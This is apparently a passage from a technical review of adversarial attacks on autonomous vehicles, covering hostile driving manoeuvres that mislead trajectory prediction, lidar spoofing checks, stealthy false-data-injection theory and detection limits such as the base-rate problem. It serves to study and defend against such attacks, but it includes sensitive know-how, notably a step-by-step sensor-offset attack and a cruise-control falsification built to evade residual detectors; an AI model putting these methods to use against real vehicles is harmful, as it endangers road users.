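A hostile manoeuvre can also make an autonomous vehicle mispredict a car's path, even when every measurement is correct. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who drives a real car along a slightly altered path. The targeted vehicle tracks the car accurately, but its prediction software forecasts a lane change that never happens.

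In one example from researchers, a car travelling beside the victim stayed within half a metre of its original path for three seconds. The average sideways error in the victim's forecasts of that car's path rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the forecast path crossed the victim's own. Under the planning rules of Apollo, an open-source driving system, the victim would have braked at 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the software allows in normal driving. The researchers also reproduced a false lane change against Apollo in a simulator, and the victim braked.

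Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on ten combinations of prediction software and traffic recordings. On average, it increased the forecasting error by 167%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the forecast was off by an average of more than 1.85 metres in the direction the attacker wanted. They regard that distance, half the width of a lane, as enough to change the victim's decisions.

These figures are for attacks on a single forecast. The attack was weaker when it had to distort every forecast for three seconds. On recordings of city traffic from the Apolloscape dataset, the average sideways error fell from 2.49 metres to 0.95 metres, and the share of errors above 1.85 metres fell from 53.6% to 22%. A planner that updates its path several times a second is therefore harder to mislead than the single-forecast results suggest.

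Hostile driving has one clear advantage over the camouflage, since the attacker may not need to know the victim's software. A path designed against one prediction model also increased the error of another in about 90% of cases. Between 15.5% and 64.7% of the effect carried over, depending on the pair of models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this transfer to patterns that prediction models share.

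### What counts as normal driving?

Zhang and colleagues imposed two limits to keep the attacking car's behaviour natural. The car had to stay within a metre of a path that a real vehicle had driven. With lanes 3.7 metres wide and cars 1.7 metres wide, a centred car can move exactly that far without leaving its lane. Its speed, acceleration and the rate at which its acceleration changed also had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the recordings.

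The second limit depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. It allowed forward acceleration or braking of up to about 1.5 metres per second squared with one collection, 2.6 with nuScenes, and 9.9 with Apolloscape. The last figure is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue in *AdvDO* that such statistics are too coarse to define realistic driving. They note that nuScenes appears to contain accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can achieve. Software has to calculate acceleration from changes in position, which magnifies small errors. With positions half a second apart, a half-metre error in one can change the calculated acceleration by 4 metres per second squared.

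Cao and colleagues reran the earlier attack on nuScenes and found that roughly 10% or more of its paths turned too sharply for a real car. When they constrained the attack using limits based on how vehicles move, its effect almost disappeared. With one prediction model, AgentFormer, the average error was 1.83 metres without an attack, 2.34 with the original attack and 1.88 with the constrained one.

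Cao and colleagues also built a stronger attack, which models how a car's speed and steering change between the recorded positions and penalises paths that come close to other vehicles or stray more than about a metre from the original route. None of its paths broke the limit on turning, yet the average error with AgentFormer rose to 3.39 metres. The earlier attack had failed under realistic limits mainly because its search was too weak, rather than because it relied on impossible driving.

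Some of that error may be a reasonable response to what the attacking car was doing. If a car has moved half a metre towards the next lane, a forecast that gives more weight to a lane change isn't simply a mistake. Cao and colleagues also ran a version that altered only the car's history and kept its current position and motion the same. The error then rose to only 2.23 metres. Altering the history alone thus produced about a quarter of the increase, and the rest depended on also changing the car's position or motion at the time of the forecast.

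They also connected the forecasts to two planners and counted collisions in 150 nuScenes scenes. When the planners followed a six-second plan without revising it, the attacks led to collisions in 26 scenes with one planner and 10 with the other. When the planners made a new plan every half second, the figures fell to 12 and 7. In both cases the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve to avoid the victim, as a real driver might.

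To check whether the paths looked acceptable, Cao and colleagues showed 50 of them on maps to five licensed drivers. On average, the drivers judged that 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules. The test was small and limited, since a driver can obey every rule and still seem odd to other people, and a path on a map doesn't show how the driving would look from the next lane.

### Staying within the law while causing a crash

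Other researchers count driving as acceptable if the attacker could defend it afterwards. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues cite a video in which a passing car caused a Tesla on Autopilot to steer off the road, and note that the passing driver appeared inconsiderate but not malicious.

Their search program, ACERO, looks for manoeuvres of this kind in a simulator. At each step it tries several movements of the attacking car and keeps the one that brings the victim closest to breaking a safety rule, such as staying in its lane or responding to a cut-in. The attacking car has to satisfy seven conditions:

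- It obeys traffic signals and signs, including speed limits.
- It stays on the correct side of the road.
- It never brakes and accelerates at the same time.
- It uses less than 60% of the available throttle, braking or steering.
- It doesn't collide with anything.
- It keeps a safe distance from the vehicle it is following.
- It keeps a safe distance when changing lanes.

Song and colleagues ran 7,000 tests on older versions of two open-source systems, openpilot and Autoware. Their program made the victim break a safety rule in 341 tests (4.9%), and in 73.3% of those the victim hit another vehicle, a person or an object. The 341 exclude any case in which the attacking car also crashed.

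In one attack, the attacking car steered towards the victim's lane as if to cut in, straightened and braked, then steered away to avoid a stationary police car. Autoware, the victim's driving software, had forecast that the attacking car would turn right. When the attacking car passed the police car, Autoware transferred this forecast to the police car and predicted that it would move aside, so the victim drove into it. Without the attacking car, the victim stopped safely.

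The 341 cases fell into 28 types of manoeuvre. In 13, the attacking car hid an obstacle or part of the road from the victim until it was too late to react. Ten involved errors in recognising, tracking or predicting other vehicles, and five involved errors in planning. In at least one of those five, the victim avoided braking only because of a badly chosen setting, which was easy to correct. Vulnerability to hostile driving therefore comes partly from ordinary software flaws, which developers can fix without identifying the attacker's purpose.

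The attacks were hard to repeat. When Song and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the attacking car's controls, about a quarter of the attempts still worked. Across 14 other weather and lighting conditions, the attacks succeeded an average of 36.8% of the time against openpilot and 22.9% against Autoware. Song and colleagues conclude that a human driver could carry out the attacks without perfect precision, which seems fair for someone willing to try several times. However, the simulated victim cars had no automatic emergency braking, which they acknowledge might have prevented some of the collisions.

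The claim that these manoeuvres look innocent is also open to question, because it rests on the seven conditions. A driver who swerves towards another lane and back may break none of them, but a witness could still find the behaviour suspicious. The paper's analysis describes the attacking car as "driving erratically" in some cases.

In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) place far fewer restrictions on the attacker. They simulate a line of cars using adaptive cruise control, with the attacker in front. The attacker may choose anything from full braking to full throttle at each moment, but cannot reverse and must keep a safe distance from the car immediately behind. The attack succeeds if two of the other cars come too close to each other. An earlier version restricted the attacker to fixed patterns such as stop-and-go driving. *D4+* reports that removing this restriction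 revealed malicious manoeuvres that the earlier version had not found.

| Work | What the attacking vehicle must do | What this still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Stay within a metre of a recorded path and within statistical limits on speed and acceleration | Some turns that a real car could not make, and repeated changes of speed |
| Cao and colleagues | Respect physical limits and stay close to a recorded path | Driving that is possible but unusual |
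| Song and colleagues | Obey selected traffic rules, limit its controls, keep safe distances and avoid crashing | Abrupt or erratic movements |
| Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues | Avoid reversing and stay clear of the car behind | Any sequence of full throttle and full braking |

An attack can meet any of these definitions and still be distinguishable from ordinary traffic. Most of the limits restrict what the car does at a single moment, such as how hard it brakes or how close it is to another vehicle. A car can stay within them all while speeding up and slowing down far more often than most drivers do.

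### Can a detector recognise the misleading path?

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the misleading paths in their own attacks often involved changes in acceleration, while most normal driving was smooth. They built a simple detector that measures how much a vehicle's acceleration varies over three seconds and raises an alarm when the variation exceeds a threshold.

The detector caught 88% of the misleading paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If that rate held on the road, a car surrounded by five ordinary vehicles would, on average, be flagging more than one of them at any time. Zhang and colleagues report that a small share of normal paths have the same pattern as the attacks and are indistinguishable from them.

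The 88% is still encouraging in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues chose the detector's threshold without using these attacks. They used only normal paths and randomly disturbed copies of them. They also trained a support vector machine, a learning algorithm, on the size and direction of each acceleration, but it performed worse than the simple threshold.

A misleading path can also be smooth. In another of their examples, the attacker's car moved into the victim's lane, but its earlier movements led the prediction software to forecast that it would continue straight ahead. The victim recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would have. The researchers had already trained the software on disturbed paths and smoothed its input, but neither measure helped because the attacker's path was smooth for most of that time. This attack may be more dangerous than a false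 cut-in because a vehicle really is entering the lane.

Smoothing a path only when the detector flags it reduced forecasting errors under attack by 12% but increased them by 6% in normal driving. Retraining the software on disturbed paths and smoothing all its input reduced errors under attack by 26% but increased them by 11% in normal driving.

Cao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained AgentFormer on their own attacks. The share of forecasts that missed the vehicle's actual path by too much fell from 44.0% to 36.4% under attack, but rose from 28.2% to 35.1% in normal traffic. Normal traffic is far more common than an attack of this kind, so this training could easily harm a fleet more than it helps.

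### Small errors in cruise control

An attacker who can falsify measurements has more freedom than one who has to drive a real car, because no vehicle needs to perform the manoeuvre. Adaptive cruise control shows how gentle such an attack could be. In the design that Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues use, a car following another sets its acceleration as follows:

$$a = K_p\,(g - g^*) + K_v\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v)$$

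Here $g$ is the measured gap to the vehicle ahead, $g^*$ is the desired gap, $v_{\text{lead}}$ and $v$ are the speeds of the leader and the car, and $K_p$ and $K_v$ set how strongly the car reacts. The car speeds up if the gap is too large or the leader is pulling away, and slows down if the gap is too small or the car is closing in on the leader.

Suppose an autonomous car and the leader it is following are both travelling at 30 metres per second, and the desired gap is 45 metres. False measurements make the leader appear to pull away at 0.2 metres per second, so the car speeds up by about that amount to keep the apparent gap at 45 metres. After a minute the real gap is only 33 metres, and the car has 0.4 seconds less to react if the leader brakes. The car never accelerates sharply, and many human drivers follow at that distance.

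At ten readings a second, the change from one false gap measurement to the next is off by only a few centimetres. The false speed agrees with the false gap, so a residual test that predicts one from the other does not flag them. A car ahead that really was pulling away at 0.2 metres per second would produce the same readings and the same response from the following car.

A trained detector may catch some of these errors, but the car-following detector that Wang and colleagues tested was less reliable on the subtlest disturbances than on the largest.

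## Is there a limit to what any attack detector can tell apart?

When false readings match those of a real car pulling away at 0.2 metres per second, a detector that has only those readings cannot tell them apart. Most attacks match genuine traffic less closely, and the best result a detector could achieve on them depends on how much the two sets of readings overlap. Statistics has an exact formula for that best result.

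### The smallest possible error

Let $P$ be the distribution of a detector's observations in genuine traffic and $Q$ their distribution under attack. An observation can be one residual or several seconds of data from every sensor. The curves $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ describe how likely an observation $y$ is in each case.

However complicated its software, a detector that answers yes or no divides all possible observations into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Call the first group $R$. The false-alarm rate is $P(R)$ and the miss rate is $1-Q(R)$, so their sum is

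$$P(R) + 1 - Q(R) = 1 - \big[Q(R) - P(R)\big]$$

The sum is smallest when the bracket is largest. Each observation in $R$ adds $q(y)-p(y)$ to the bracket, so $R$ should contain every observation that is more likely under attack and no others. The largest value the bracket can reach is called the total variation distance, and it equals half the area between the two curves:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(y)-q(y)|\,dy$$

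The smallest possible sum of the two error rates is therefore $1 - TV(P,Q)$, which is also the area where the curves overlap. If genuine traffic and attacks never produce the same observation, the distance is 1 and a perfect detector is possible. If the distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the two error rates always add up to 1, so no detector does better than a coin toss, which gives 50% false alarms and 50% misses.

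*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses this bound to define how hard an attack on a camera-guided machine is to detect. An attack is "strictly stealthy" if no detector can do better than random guessing. It is "ε-stealthy" if no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε.

The bound applies to every possible detector, even one trained on unlimited data, but only for a given set of observations. Processing those observations can't increase the distance between the distributions. If a clue in the camera image is lost during object detection, a detector that uses only the tracked positions can't recover it. Giving the detector the image as well may increase the distance and lower the bound.

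### How much do more frames help?

Suppose, as an illustration, that residuals in genuine traffic follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack shifts the mean to $\mu$. The two curves cross at $\mu/2$, so the best detector raises an alarm above that point. Both errors are then equally likely, and their sum is

$$2\,\Phi(-\mu/2)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a value from the standard bell curve falls below $x$. With a shift of 1, the detector has 31% false alarms and 31% misses, a sum of 0.62. With a shift of 3, each error is about 7% and the sum is 0.13. For a van with an expected error of 0.3 metres, these shifts would be 0.3 and 0.9 metres.

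Averaging several frames can turn the first case into the second. If the errors in $n$ frames are independent, averaging divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ and leaves the shift unchanged. Nine frames with a shift of 1 are therefore as informative as one frame with a shift of 3, and a camera running at ten frames a second takes nine in under a second. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) likewise argues that a history of measurements helps most against small, persistent attacks.

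Real frames help less because errors within one manoeuvre are correlated. If a driver changes lanes faster than the model expects, the prediction is wrong in the same direction frame after frame. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) reports that modern object detectors also misclassify objects, or misplace their boxes, for several time steps in a row, even without an attack. The malware in that paper exploits this by disguising its changes as sensor noise.

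A simple model splits each residual into one part that stays the same throughout the manoeuvre and another that is new in every frame. If the shared part accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, the average of $n$ frames has a variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

Adding more frames shrinks only the second term. The table uses an illustrative shift of 1 per frame, and its last two rows use a shared fraction of one half. The last two columns show how many attacks the best detector would catch at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance.

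| Evidence | Equivalent shift in a single frame | Smallest sum of errors | Attacks caught at 1 false alarm in 100 | Attacks caught at 1 false alarm in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 1.00 | 0.62 | 9% | 2% |
| Nine independent frames | 3.00 | 0.13 | 75% | 46% |
| Nine correlated frames | 1.34 | 0.50 | 16% | 4% |
| Unlimited correlated frames | 1.41 | 0.48 | 18% | 5% |

When errors are correlated, watching the same manoeuvre for more than nine frames adds almost nothing. The table also shows that a low sum of errors can be misleading. With nine independent frames, the sum is only 0.13, but a detector limited to one false alarm in 1,000 would still miss more than half of the attacks.

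Correlation between errors in different frames can also help the detector, if the attack doesn't follow the pattern of genuine errors. Suppose the false shift alternates between +1 and −1 over eight frames. The smallest possible sum of the false-alarm and miss rates is 0.16 if the errors are independent, but 0.05 if the frames share half the error variance, because comparing neighbouring frames cancels the shared error. An attacker therefore does better with an error that persists, as a real driver's deviation would.

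Published detectors give a rough idea of how much attacks and unusual traffic overlap in practice. The two error rates of the acceleration test by Zhang and colleagues add up to 0.39. The best possible detector for that mix of attacks and traffic would have a sum of 0.39 or less, apart from sampling error, but nobody has measured how much less. The best detector on the R-U-MAAD benchmark of abnormal driving had a sum of about 0.81 when set to catch 95% of abnormal moments. That high sum may be due more to the detector's weakness than to overlap in the traffic, since the human labellers could classify most of the same moments.

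### Attacks hidden in a machine's normal behaviour

Control engineers have studied undetectable attacks on physical systems such as power grids and water networks. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) assumes that linear equations describe the system exactly, with no noise. It also assumes that the attacker knows the equations and the system's full state at every moment, and has unlimited computing power. An attack is undetectable if the system could produce the same measurements in normal operation.

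A static monitor checks each set of measurements on its own, so it can't detect an attack that changes the state of the plant. A dynamic monitor also checks how the measurements change over time, so it is much harder to deceive: the attacker's signal has to agree with the plant's equations at every instant. An active monitor adds a test signal that the attacker doesn't know. This exposes some attacks, such as replaying old measurements, but not the worst ones. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to everything else, so an attack that was invisible without the test signal remains invisible with it.

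The cruise-control attack described earlier nearly meets this condition, because the theory treats the starting state as unknown and the leader could have been going slightly faster from the start. In practice, a monitor already tracking the leader could detect the sudden change of 0.2 metres per second when the attack began, if the sensors were accurate enough.

Noise can hide a change that small. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable when noise is added, and that noise also allows new attacks, whose signals stay within the noise's usual statistics. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) calculate how much damage such attacks can do. They assume a known linear plant, independent bell-curve noise, a Kalman filter (a standard method that combines predictions with measurements),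 and an attacker who replaces the commands sent to the plant but can't predict the noise.

Under these assumptions, a strictly stealthy attack can't make the filter's estimates any worse. An attacker who wants to do damage must accept some risk of detection. Bai and colleagues measure this risk by how quickly the detector's false-alarm rate can shrink as readings accumulate, while it still catches the attack with a fixed probability. At stealth level $\epsilon$, the rate falls roughly no faster than $e^{-\epsilon k}$ after $k$ readings. With one measured quantity, the attack can multiply the variance of the residuals by at most a factor $d$, where

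$$d - 1 - \ln d = 2\epsilon$$

For an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.01, $d$ is 1.21. If residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.30 metres, the attack would raise it to 0.33 metres, which is hardly dangerous. Evidence also builds up over time, so after a minute at ten readings a second, the false-alarm rate could be as low as about one in 400.

Bai and colleagues reach this reassuring result partly by excluding systems in which an attacker can change the internal state without changing the measurements. They also consider attacks on commands rather than sensors, and an attacker who falsifies sensor readings can sometimes do far more damage.

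*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker who controls some of the sensors can destabilise a plant without setting off its failure detector. *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2016) studies the residual test that squares and scales each prediction error. It treats the attack as a control problem with the alarm threshold as a constraint, and calculates the largest disturbance the attacker can cause. This limit is specific to that test, unlike the total variation bound, which applies to every detector.

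The worst cases involve an unstable plant, one in which a small error would keep growing if the controller didn't correct it. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) finds that, for linear systems, an attacker who can falsify any of the sensors can push such a plant arbitrarily far from its intended state if its controller normally keeps it stable. The attack works in four steps:

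1. The attacker adds a tiny offset to the sensor readings.
2. The controller corrects the apparent error and moves the plant slightly off course.
3. The attacker increases the offset at the rate at which the plant's real error grows.
4. The offset cancels the real error in the readings, so the plant appears to be on course.

For example, if the error grows by 20% a second, an offset of 1 centimetre becomes 2.4 metres after 30 seconds. The readings that reach the detector stay close to normal throughout.

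Khazraei and colleagues extend this result to nonlinear systems that use cameras. In their lane-keeping example, the attacker shifts the images so that the car appears to be in the centre of its lane while it drifts out. They also find that a controller that corrects errors quickly can make the attack harder to detect, because it soon brings the false readings back to normal. Simple models of a car don't quite fit the condition. With the wheels straight, a small error in heading carries the car sideways at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one, though this would still take it out of its lane.

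### What changes when the "plant" is other people's driving?

The control results assume that the detector has access to the commands sent to the plant. A self-driving car has access to its own steering and braking commands, but not to those of the van next to it. A detector monitoring the van must therefore treat every plausible decision by the van's driver as normal. Normal behavior could explain a much wider range of measurements for the van than for a power grid or the car's own engine, which gives an attacker more ways to make an attack look normal.

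A real detector also lacks the exact $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ that the best detector in the derivation above compares. Its designers have to estimate $P$ from recordings, and $P$ changes with the road, the weather and local driving habits. They can only guess at $Q$, because the attacker chooses it and can change it after studying the detector.

In the system that Bai and colleagues analyse, residuals are independent when there is no attack, so a detector can spot an attack that makes each residual depend on the last. In traffic, real lane changes also produce runs of related residuals, so this dependence is weaker evidence of an attack.

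Real attackers also have less knowledge and control than the theory assumes. Khazraei and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system fully, to study the worst case, and they doubt that physical spoofing could produce the necessary camera images. Their attacker instead alters the images inside the car's software. An attacker who paints a vehicle has much less control, and the camouflage described earlier barely worked on an object detector it had not been designed for. The theory proves that some attacks are undetectable under stated conditions, but it doesn't show that a roadside attacker could carry them out.

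Attackers benefit from how little time a detector has in traffic. Many of the control results concern long-running processes, in which a detector can gather evidence over thousands of readings. Khazraei and colleagues note that a detector may eventually catch an attack that counts as stealthy under a definition like that of Bai and colleagues. When a van seems to be cutting in 20 metres ahead, the detector has only a few seconds, and the frames from those seconds are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent readings.

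### Hostile driving that matches innocent driving

A detector for hostile manoeuvres faces the same bound. Let $P$ describe cut-ins by innocent drivers and $Q$ describe cut-ins by drivers who want to cause a crash. If the sensors can't measure any difference between how the two groups drive, $P$ equals $Q$, the total variation distance is 0, and every detector's error rates add up to at least 1. Better sensors don't change this if they only measure the same path more accurately.

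Detection is also limited when only some attacks imitate innocent driving. Suppose a share $s$ of hostile manoeuvres follow the same distribution as innocent ones. The total variation distance between hostile and innocent manoeuvres is then at most $1-s$, so a detector's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least $s$. In a hypothetical case where 60% of hostile manoeuvres were perfect imitations, the sum could not fall below 0.6, even if the detector recognised all the others.

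The comparison is between distributions, so a path that both groups sometimes drive can still provide evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a manoeuvre $y$ is hostile:

$$\text{odds after seeing } y = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \times \text{odds before}$$

If hostile drivers make a particular abrupt cut-in twice as often as innocent drivers do, seeing it doubles the odds that the driver is hostile. An attacker who knows this can choose a gentler cut-in, provided it still has the intended effect on the car.

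The limit applies only to what the detector observes. A second vehicle boxing the car in, or the same van making the same manoeuvre ten minutes earlier, may help distinguish an attack from ordinary driving when the van's path alone can't. For a single unremarkable cut-in, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds of an attack don't change and the detector's estimate depends entirely on how common hostile drivers are.

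### Why most alarms may be false

The frequency of attacks matters even for a detector that separates them from ordinary traffic quite well. Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. That share, 2 in 100,000, is the base rate.

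Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000. It then raises two true alarms and about one false alarm a day, so 66% of its alarms are true. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms are true. Missing some intrusions makes much less difference. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions but keeps the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still true.

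The same calculation for a car needs a base rate, and any figure here is an illustration. Suppose a car meets one attack in a million encounters with other vehicles, and its detector catches 98% of attacks and flags 1% of genuine encounters. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.98}{0.000001 \times 0.98 + 0.999999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0001$$

A million encounters thus produce about 10,000 false alarms and one true alarm. To make half the alarms true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in a million. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are true. At the same base rate, the acceleration test by Zhang and colleagues would produce about 300,000 false alarms for each true one.

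Axelsson expected human operators to lose faith in a detector and start ignoring it if half of its alarms were false. He based this on research in power stations, mills and ships, since he knew of no such experiments in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise, which suit an office network better than a car 20 metres behind a van. A car that responds automatically won't learn to ignore the detector, so it will keep reacting to false alarms, for example by braking unnecessarily.

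The comparison with computer networks is imperfect because Axelsson used a figure of two intrusions a day, while nobody has a reliable count of attempted attacks per encounter on public roads. He also acknowledges that his probabilities are subjective and that he simplifies by treating all intrusions as equally easy to detect. Even so, the conclusion holds over a wide range of attack rates. If attacks were a hundred times more common than in the illustration, only about one alarm in 100 would be true.

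### Per check, per encounter or per hour?

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. A detector that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, a rate that may look excellent in a research paper, it averages 36 false alarms an hour.

Correlation between checks doesn't change this average, but it changes how the alarms are spread out. Suppose each encounter lasts five seconds and so involves 50 checks. If the checks were independent, 4.9% of genuine encounters would produce at least one alarm. If all 50 checks in an encounter gave the same result, only 0.1% of encounters would produce any alarm, but each of those would produce 50. The correlated detector would therefore interrupt far fewer journeys.

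Axelsson calls this the "unit of analysis problem" and avoids it by treating ten log records as one event. For a car, the useful unit is probably the encounter or the hour of driving, because a rate per encounter or per hour shows how often a passenger experiences an unnecessary response. Designers can require several suspicious results in a row before the detector raises an alarm, but this delays the response and prevents fewer false alarms when the errors are correlated.

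### What can a test with no false alarms show?

Suppose a team runs its detector on 4,000 independent frames of genuine traffic and gets no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate per frame is $f$, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^{4000}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 0.00075. The team can rule out higher rates at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At ten checks a second, a rate of 0.00075 would mean about 27 false alarms an hour.

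If a test produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of independent frames tested. The figures below use this approximation for a detector that makes ten checks a second.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Independent frames needed with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| At most 27 false alarms an hour | 4,000 |
| At most one an hour | 108,000 |
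| At most one in 1,000 hours | 108 million |

Frames from the same manoeuvre aren't independent, so the real requirement is higher. If the 4,000 frames came from 80 manoeuvres of 50 frames each, and the detector gave the same answer for every frame of a manoeuvre, the test would amount to only 80 trials. It could not rule out false alarms in up to 3.7% of manoeuvres. A test report should state the number of separate manoeuvres as well as the number of frames.

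A large test can also give misleading results if its traffic is too uniform. Axelsson discusses an evaluation in which Lincoln Labs tested intrusion detectors on simulated network traffic for DARPA, the US defence research agency. When the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, detection rates fell sharply, but false-alarm rates didn't rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the harmless background traffic had stayed the same, which would favour detectors that define normal traffic too narrowly. He couldn't check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

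The equivalent mistake in driving would be to test a detector against many new attacks but only familiar traffic. A detector that raises few false alarms over a million frames of steady motorway driving could still raise many at a busy slip road, where real vehicles often cut in.

### What if someone is targeting the car?

An average over all traffic may badly understate the risk to a particular car. An attacker may target a particular passenger or company, or wait at one junction where the attack works best. For a car exposed to such an attacker, attacks could be far more common than one in a million encounters. The table uses the same illustrative detector, with 98% detection and 1% false alarms, and changes only the base rate.

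| Illustrative base rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 encounters | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 | About half |

This objection is right that the same alarm should carry more weight in a car that someone has threatened, or at a junction where other cars have just reported phantom objects. But the detector usually doesn't know which car is the target. If one car in 10,000 faced an attack in one of every 100 encounters and the rest faced none, the base rate across the fleet would still be one attack per million encounters. About half the alarms in the targeted car would be true, compared with about one in 10,000 across the fleet. Making the detector more sensitive in every car would protect the target but cause more false alarms in all the others.

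Alarms themselves can help identify the target. With the illustrative detector, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 98, the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate. If the probability of an attack starts at one in a million, two independent alarms about the same encounter raise it to about 1%, and three raise it to 48%. Three alarms from consecutive frames would raise it much less, because whatever made the first frame look suspicious probably affected the other two.

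## Does a false object behave differently from a real one?

Independent alarms are more informative than repeated ones, so a detector benefits from evidence other than how closely a vehicle follows its forecast path. A phantom object may have no earlier detections, fail to block laser light, or move in a way that does not suit its class. A consistency check tests whether two pieces of evidence about the same object agree. Each check works only if the attacker has left some property of the fake unconvincing.

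### An object without a past

A real vehicle 8 metres ahead was somewhere else a moment earlier, and the car has usually seen it there. An attacker who spoofs a lidar can make a vehicle appear in an empty lane from one scan to the next. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built a check on this difference and named it 3D-TC2. It takes four steps for each new lidar scan, or frame:

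1. An object detector draws boxes around the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the new frame.
2. A separate program, MotionNet, receives only earlier frames, 20 by default. It forecasts what each cell of an overhead grid should now contain, such as a vehicle, a pedestrian or background.
3. The software lays the boxes over the grid.
4. It finds the most common label among the cells inside each box. If that label differs from the class of the box, it marks the object as possibly spoofed.

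A phantom car that has only just appeared should therefore sit mostly on cells labelled "background".

You and colleagues tested the check on ten nuScenes scenes of about 20 seconds each. They added the lidar points of a fake car, 5 to 8 metres ahead, to each of 362 frames, then did the same with a fake pedestrian and a fake cyclist. One object detector, PointPillars, reported 353 of the fake cars, and the check flagged 348 of those (98.6%). Another, SECOND, reported 349, and the check flagged 343 (98.3%). The paper calls this percentage the detection success rate. It excludes fakes that the object detector missed, which is reasonable because the car would not react to them.

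The paper also gives a recall of about 92% for cars, but You and colleagues define recall as how well the check identifies both spoofed and genuine objects. Recall normally means the share of attacks that a detector catches, which here would be the 98% figure again. For fake cyclists with SECOND, recall was 93.8% even though the check caught only 45.8% of the fakes, so genuine objects must count heavily towards recall. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, and readers can't calculate one from the recall.

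Smaller fakes were harder to catch. The check flagged 57% of fake pedestrians with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND. It did flag 95% of fake cyclists with PointPillars, but this may mean little because it could easily flag real cyclists too. In unaltered frames, MotionNet correctly labelled fewer than 10% of the cells inside cyclists' boxes.

MotionNet also has no earlier frames of a real vehicle that comes out from behind a parked lorry. The cells the vehicle enters are therefore likely to carry the label "background", and the rule then marks the vehicle as a fake, even though it may be dangerous. You et al. did not test this case separately. In these recordings 20 frames cover about a second, so the false alarm should clear soon after the vehicle comes into view, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 30 metres in that time.

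An ordinary cut-in causes less trouble, because the car has normally been tracking the van in the next lane. The majority rule also leaves room for a change of course. If a van is 2 metres wide and MotionNet forecasts its position perfectly, its box can be almost a metre off to one side before most of the cells under it are background. The same margin applies to a false drift. The painted pattern in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* displaced the van's box by only about half a metre, so the box would still pass a rule of this kind.

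The test also used an attack that was easy to detect, because each fake object appeared in only one frame and all the frames before it were clean. An attacker who wants to get past the tracker's smoothing will keep the fake in place for longer, so earlier frames will contain it too. In the same year, other researchers followed a moving car and aimed false lidar signals at it, which would allow an attack over many frames. You et al. knew of this work but left that kind of attack to future work.

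### The same idea with laser points

Boxes often fit badly around small or distant objects. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, therefore looked for a past in the lidar points themselves:

1. The software estimates how each point in the recent frames has moved, with a penalty if neighbouring points in one cluster move differently.
2. It uses these estimates to shift the points of ten earlier frames, which span one second, to where they should be now.
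3. It adds the new frame and keeps a record of which points are old and which are new.
4. It groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point.
5. It raises an alarm if enough remains.

The score for what remained at step 4 averaged 4.3 in genuine frames, where in principle nothing should remain, and 35.3 in attacked frames. Cho and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 15.

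ADoPT was compared with 3D-TC2 and CARLO, a 2020 check that tests whether laser pulses pass through space that a solid vehicle should block. The "dense" attacks came from the 3D-TC2 test and used up to 200 false points. The "sparse" attack used up to 64 and imitated only cars. All figures are percentages. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine frames that each check flagged.

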